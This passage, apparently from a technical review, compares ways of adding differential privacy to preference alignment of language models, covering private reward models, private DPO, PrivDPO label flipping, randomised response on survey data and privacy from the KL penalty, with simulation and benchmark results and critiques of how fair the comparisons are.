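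### The case for the reward model

Cho and Sun give three reasons for adding noise only to the reward model. One is the size of the gradients. With a linear reward head they have a known limit, 2L, so DP-SGD can avoid the bias that comes from shortening them. With DPO, the gradient for one record is

−(1/η) × (1 − σ(z)) × (∇log π(winner) − ∇log π(loser)),

where z is the winner's lead in the reward that the policy implies, and ∇ is the gradient with respect to the policy's weights. Since ∇log π equals ∇π/π, Cho and Sun argue that the gradient can become arbitrarily large when the policy gives an answer a very small probability. PPO has the same problem. Its own clipping limits the incentive to change an answer's probability in one update, but it does not limit the gradient.

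This argument is too broad. A language model scores each possible next token (a word or part of a word) and turns the scores into probabilities with a softmax function. The gradient of a log-probability with respect to those scores is never longer than √2, however small the probability. The effect of the deeper layers' weights on the scores has no simple limit, and the gradient for a long answer is the sum of the gradients for many tokens. But a reward model's gradient has no simple limit either if developers train its deeper layers, so the relevant difference is between training one linear layer and training a deep network.

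Another reason is that the reward model uses the privacy budget only once. If developers use the same comparisons to train a private reward model and then a policy with private training, they must split either the budget or the data between the two stages. For a linear reward, halving the data doubles the squared sampling error and quadruples the squared privacy error. Developers avoid this extra error if the policy stage can use public prompts.

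In Cho and Sun's method, the reference policy still writes the answers. Noise in a policy's weights can damage its writing, but a noisy reward model used for best-of-N can at worst pick a poor answer from those the reference policy wrote. Cho and Sun give the example of a prompt asking for a chief executive's phone number. Their reward model, trained at ε = 1, picked an invented number when it had 2 or 4 candidates and a refusal when it had 8, 16 or 32. The human label for that prompt favoured the refusal.

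This protection depends on best-of-N, which requires N draws for every reply. If developers instead train the policy on the noisy rewards with PPO, its writing can still get worse, as it apparently did in the user-level experiment on summaries at ε = 3.

### Three methods in simulation

Cho and Sun compared three ways to protect whole records, using seven features, ε = 1 and 30 trials per setting. The first method trained a private reward model and used the closed-form policy. The second, private DPO, applied DP-SGD to the policy's weights. The third, a two-stage method, trained a private reward model on half the comparisons and then used DP-SGD to update the policy on the other half.

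The two-stage method is only loosely related to ordinary PPO, because it uses the reward model's scores for pairs already in the data and never generates new answers. Ordinary PPO makes several passes over each batch, which complicates the privacy accounting. Wu, Inan and colleagues made one pass in their private PPO and used larger batches.

At η = 0.5 with 1,000 comparisons, the suboptimality gap was 0.024 for the private reward model, 0.059 for the two-stage method and 0.270 for private DPO. These gaps are 0.43, 1.06 and 4.80 times the most that training could gain. A ratio above 1 means the trained policy is worse than the reference, so only the private reward model helped on average.

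The next table gives the share of runs in which the policy fell below the reference. The figures in brackets are the average change in penalised value compared with the reference.

| η | Comparisons | Private reward model | Private DPO | Two private stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 100 | 87% (−0.070) | 100% (−0.374) | 100% (−0.268) |
| 0.5 | 1,000 | 7% (+0.032) | 100% (−0.214) | 47% (−0.003) |
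| 1 | 100 | 97% (−0.096) | 90% (−0.118) | 97% (−0.166) |
| 1 | 1,000 | 0% (+0.064) | 3% (+0.064) | 13% (+0.034) |
| 2 | 100 | 80% (−0.135) | 30% (+0.013) | 77% (−0.100) |
| 2 | 1,000 | 0% (+0.116) | 0% (+0.093) | 10% (+0.066) |

At η = 2 with 100 comparisons, private DPO does better than the private reward model, with a gap of 0.176 compared with 0.323. However, the untrained reference policy has a gap of about 0.186, so private DPO did better mostly because it barely changed the policy. With 1,000 comparisons, the private reward model does better, with a gap of 0.070 compared with 0.093 for private DPO.

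### Why the winner depends on η

The closed-form policy multiplies noise in the reward by η, but not noise that developers add directly to the policy's weights. In the earlier Gaussian example, noise z in the reward weights causes a gap of η|z|²/2. The same noise in the policy's weights moves the centre of its answers by |z|, which causes a gap of |z|²/(2η).

The two gaps are equal at η = 1. Adding the same noise to the policy instead of the reward makes the gap four times as large at η = 0.5 and a quarter as large at η = 2. The simulations with 100 comparisons roughly follow this pattern. As η rises from 0.5 to 2, the gap grows from about 0.13 to 0.32 for the private reward model and shrinks from about 0.43 to 0.18 for private DPO.

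For a linear policy, the choice between the two methods may matter less than the training settings. If the simulated policy is linear in the same features as the reward, private DPO at η = 1 minimises the same loss as the private reward model. The results at η = 1 are nearly identical, with a gap of about 0.043 for both methods at 1,000 comparisons. At any other η, private DPO would match the private reward model if developers multiplied the gradient cap by 1/η and the learning rate by η².

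Part of private DPO's failure at η = 0.5 may come from its settings. Doubling the data from 500 to 1,000 comparisons should have reduced the harm from privacy noise, but the policy's average shortfall against the reference rose from 0.196 to 0.214. Cho and Sun tried gradient caps of L, 2L and 4L at η = 0.5, and the larger caps made both private DPO and the two-stage method worse. They conclude that raising the cap is not a reliable remedy. But a larger cap also adds more noise to each update, and they do not report lowering the learning rate to compensate.

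The two-stage method's worse performance is easier to attribute to its design, because it trains its reward model on half the data and then adds noise a second time. On average, it did worse than the private reward model in every setting except η = 2 with 100 comparisons.

### The language model test

Cho and Sun also compared the methods on Gemma-2B-IT, using 32,000 of Anthropic's comparisons for training and 8,000 for testing. In each test pair, the model had to give the preferred answer the higher score.

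| Method | ε = 0.5 | ε = 1 | ε = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private reward model | 58.9% | 59.4% | 59.7% |
| Private DPO | 51.9% | 51.9% | 52.0% |
| Two private stages | 53.0% | 52.9% | 52.8% |

The private reward model is clearly better at this test, but the test does not measure all three methods the same way. The reward model's score is its predicted reward, while the two policies' score is the total log-probability of the answer, which tends to be lower for longer answers because every extra token reduces it.

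DPO trains a policy to raise the preferred answer's probability relative to the reference policy, not to make its total probability higher than the other answer's. Suppose the reference gives a long preferred answer a log-probability of −200 and a short rejected one −100, and training changes these to −190 and −110. The policy has learned the preference, but Cho and Sun's test would still count the pair as wrong. They do not report the untrained Gemma's score on the test, so the results do not show how much either policy learned.

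The two methods also train very different numbers of weights. The reward head has 2,049, while the policies' adapters (small sets of extra weights that developers train in place of the full network) have 102,400. Cho and Sun acknowledge that the comparison is not at equal size and argue that each method should use its natural form. That is reasonable for choosing between complete methods, but the experiment cannot separate the effect of where the noise is added from the effect of training fifty times as many weights.

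Raising ε from 0.5 to 2, which reduces the noise, hardly changed any of the scores. Privacy noise may therefore not be what limited the policies, and running each method without noise would have tested this. The most important limitation is that nobody graded the answers. Cho and Sun report what best-of-N returned only for the phone number request.

### Training the policy directly with label privacy

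Developers can train either the reward model or the policy with a private optimiser. *Improved Algorithms for Differentially Private Language Model Alignment* (Chen, Tang and colleagues, 2025) uses a private version of the common optimiser AdamW for both DPO and each stage of RLHF. But protecting whole records this way is difficult if developers train every weight of a large policy.

*Private Direct Preference Optimization for LLM Alignment* (August 2026) reports such a failure. Even at the very loose setting of ε = 16, DPO with DP-SGD on a Qwen model with 3 billion parameters reached only 55% accuracy on Anthropic's test pairs, compared with 64% without privacy. Accuracy here is the share of pairs in which training raised the preferred answer's probability, relative to the reference model, more than the other answer's. The noise had a standard deviation of 0.37 in each weight, so over 3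 billion weights the noise vector was about 300 times as long as the largest possible sum of 64 gradients, each capped at length 1. Changing the cap did not help.

The paper's own method, PrivDPO, protects only the label. For a given pair of answers, swapping the label changes the DPO gradient along a single direction, which depends only on the text. Let ψ be the probability that the policy's implied reward gives to the choice the person did not make. Ordinary DPO moves the policy along this direction, towards the preferred answer, by an amount proportional to ψ. PrivDPO replaces ψ with

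- ψ + 1/(e^ε − 1), with probability e^ε/(e^ε + 1), or
- ψ − 1 − 1/(e^ε − 1), otherwise.

At ε = 1 and ψ = 0.4, the policy moves towards the preferred answer by 0.98 in 73% of cases and away from it by 1.18 in the other 27%. The average update is still 0.4, so the noise adds no bias. Swapping the label exchanges the probabilities of these two updates, which gives label privacy with δ = 0.

On the Anthropic data, PrivDPO came close to DPO without privacy at ε = 1.

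| Policy | PrivDPO, ε = 0.5 | PrivDPO, ε = 1 | Uncorrected flips, ε = 1 | DPO without privacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-2.8B | 56.9% | 59.8% | 58.8% | 62.5% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 59.4% | 63.6% | 60.3% | 64.8% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 61.1% | 64.9% | 62.7% | 66.2% |

This study also used GPT-4.1 to judge the policies' answers. At ε = 0.5, across three datasets and three models, PrivDPO won 61–86% of comparisons with the model before preference training and 40–50% with non-private DPO. A Qwen policy with 32 billion parameters reached 65.2% accuracy at ε = 0.5, so the method also works at a size where DP-SGD would need far more memory.

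These comparisons are limited because most of the results come from a single random seed, and because the private and non-private policies had different supervised training. Ordinary fine-tuning on the preferred answers would reveal the labels, so PrivDPO starts from a model trained equally on both answers in each pair.

The researchers also measured how much better an attacker could guess the labels of training pairs than those of new pairs, after subtracting the difference already present in the base model. This advantage was 7 to 10 percentage points for non-private DPO and less than one point for PrivDPO at ε = 0.5.

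### PrivDPO is corrected label flipping

PrivDPO's two updates are the same as those from flipping the labels with randomised response and then training DPO with Ray Chowdhury and colleagues' corrected loss, divided by s. When the reported label is the true one, the gradient of that loss is proportional to ψ + (1−q)/s, which equals ψ + 1/(e^ε − 1). When the label has been flipped, the gradient matches PrivDPO's other value.

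Given this equivalence, PrivDPO's advantage over uncorrected flips comes from the correction and does not show that adding the noise to the policy is better. Some of the advantage may also come from how far each policy moved during training. For the Qwen policy at ε = 1, uncorrected flips produced an average implied reward lead of 0.109, compared with 0.316 for PrivDPO and 0.393 without privacy. A larger η or a higher learning rate might close part of that gap.

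The equivalence also suggests a way to train for longer with less privacy loss. PrivDPO draws new noise each time it uses a record, so three passes over the data bring the total privacy loss to 3ε. If developers instead randomly flip or keep each label once and save the result, they can make any number of passes without further privacy loss, because training on the saved labels is post-processing. They could also use the saved labels to train both a reward model and a DPO policy, and keep whichever works better.

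### Label noise against gradient noise on survey data

*Differential Privacy Protected Preference Alignment on Survey Derived Data* (October 2026) also found that label noise did better than DP-SGD. The task was to predict a group's typical answers to questions from the World Values Survey, an international survey of beliefs and social norms. The researchers took the median answer to each of 94 questions, had a language model rewrite every question 20 times, and trained models with 8 and 9 billion parameters to choose the median answer.

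Without privacy, the 9-billion-parameter model had an average error of 0.092 of the answer scale. Its best result was 0.089 with randomised response and 0.145 with DP-SGD. But the randomised response result is at ε = 16, where the chance that the method changes even one of the 1,500 training labels is about one in 2,000. At that setting it adds practically no noise and offers practically no protection. The DP-SGD result is at ε = 513, which offers even less protection.

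A second task is more informative because it includes ε = 1. The models had to reproduce the distribution of opinions in a country. Similarity to the real distribution was 0.686 before training and 0.843 after training without privacy. Randomised response reached 0.748 at ε = 1 and 0.836 at ε = 5, while DP-SGD reached at most 0.705.

Even so, DP-SGD protects whole records here, while randomised response protects only the labels. According to the study, equal values of ε do not imply equal protection across its methods. In the survey task, as the paper describes it, randomised response also randomises the label of each of a question's 20 rewrites separately. All 20 share one true answer, so the guarantee for that answer weakens from ε to 20ε.

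The study supports adding noise to labels when only the labels are sensitive. It provides little evidence on whether to train a reward model or a policy on those labels, because it has no reward model and its survey task produces ratings instead of text.

### Privacy from the KL penalty

Developers may not need to add any noise if they release only a few answers. Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025) point out in *KL-regularization Itself is Differentially Private in Bandits and RLHF* that the closed-form policy already chooses its answers at random, and that this randomness can hide a single label.

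Suppose changing one label changes each answer's reward by at most c. In the closed-form policy, this changes each numerator π₀(a|x) × exp(η r(x, a)) and the sum Z(x) by at most a factor of e^(ηc) each. The probability of any answer therefore changes by at most a factor of e^(2ηc), so one sampled answer has label privacy with ε = 2ηc.

For a linear reward with good coverage, c shrinks in proportion to d/n. If the features and the reward weights have length at most 1, the formula from Zhang, Shi and colleagues gives an ε of about 0.03 for one answer with 20 features, 10,000 evenly spread comparisons and η = 1. Raising η to 10, which weakens the KL penalty, raises ε to about 0.3, so a stronger penalty gives more privacy.

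The privacy loss adds up with each answer. Under basic composition, about 30 answers at η = 1 would use up a budget of ε = 1, so the method does not suit a public chatbot that answers millions of questions. The guarantee also does not cover the policy's weights, so developers cannot publish them. With a private reward model, developers can run such a chatbot and publish the policy's weights, but the rewards are less exact.

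The result also assumes that training produces the exact closed-form policy. If every answer's probability is instead within a factor of e^b of its exact value, the guarantee weakens from ε to ε + 2b. For a language model, nobody can check this condition over all possible texts.

### Which comparisons are like for like?

Only some of these comparisons hold the type of privacy fixed, and those that do differ in other ways.

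| Comparison | Same type of privacy? | Other important differences |
|---|---|---|
| Private reward model and private policies, simulations | Yes, whole records | Gradient scale; the two-stage method splits the data |
| Private reward model and private policies, Gemma | Yes, whole records | Scores measure different things; 2,049 and 102,400 trained weights |
| PrivDPO and uncorrected flips | Yes, labels | Only PrivDPO corrects the bias; neither uses a reward model |
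| PrivDPO and DPO with DP-SGD | No, labels against whole records | ε of 0.5 or 1 against 16 |
| Randomised response and DP-SGD, survey data | No, labels against whole records | No reward model |
| KL penalty and private reward model | No, labels in a few sampled answers against all uses of the model | The KL result is a proof without an experiment |

A fair test of label privacy would randomly flip labels once, then use the same noisy labels to train one group of policies with corrected DPO and another with PPO on a corrected reward model. Any difference in the graded answers would then come from the training method.

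When privacy covers whole records, a fair test would give the reward model and the policy the same number of trained weights and tune the gradient cap and learning rate separately for each. A judge would then compare the private DPO policy's answers with the answers that the private reward model selects from the reference policy. If private DPO did as well, the reward model's current advantage would come mostly from its small linear head. If it still did worse, the result would support Cho and Sun's view that adding the noise to the policy is worse.
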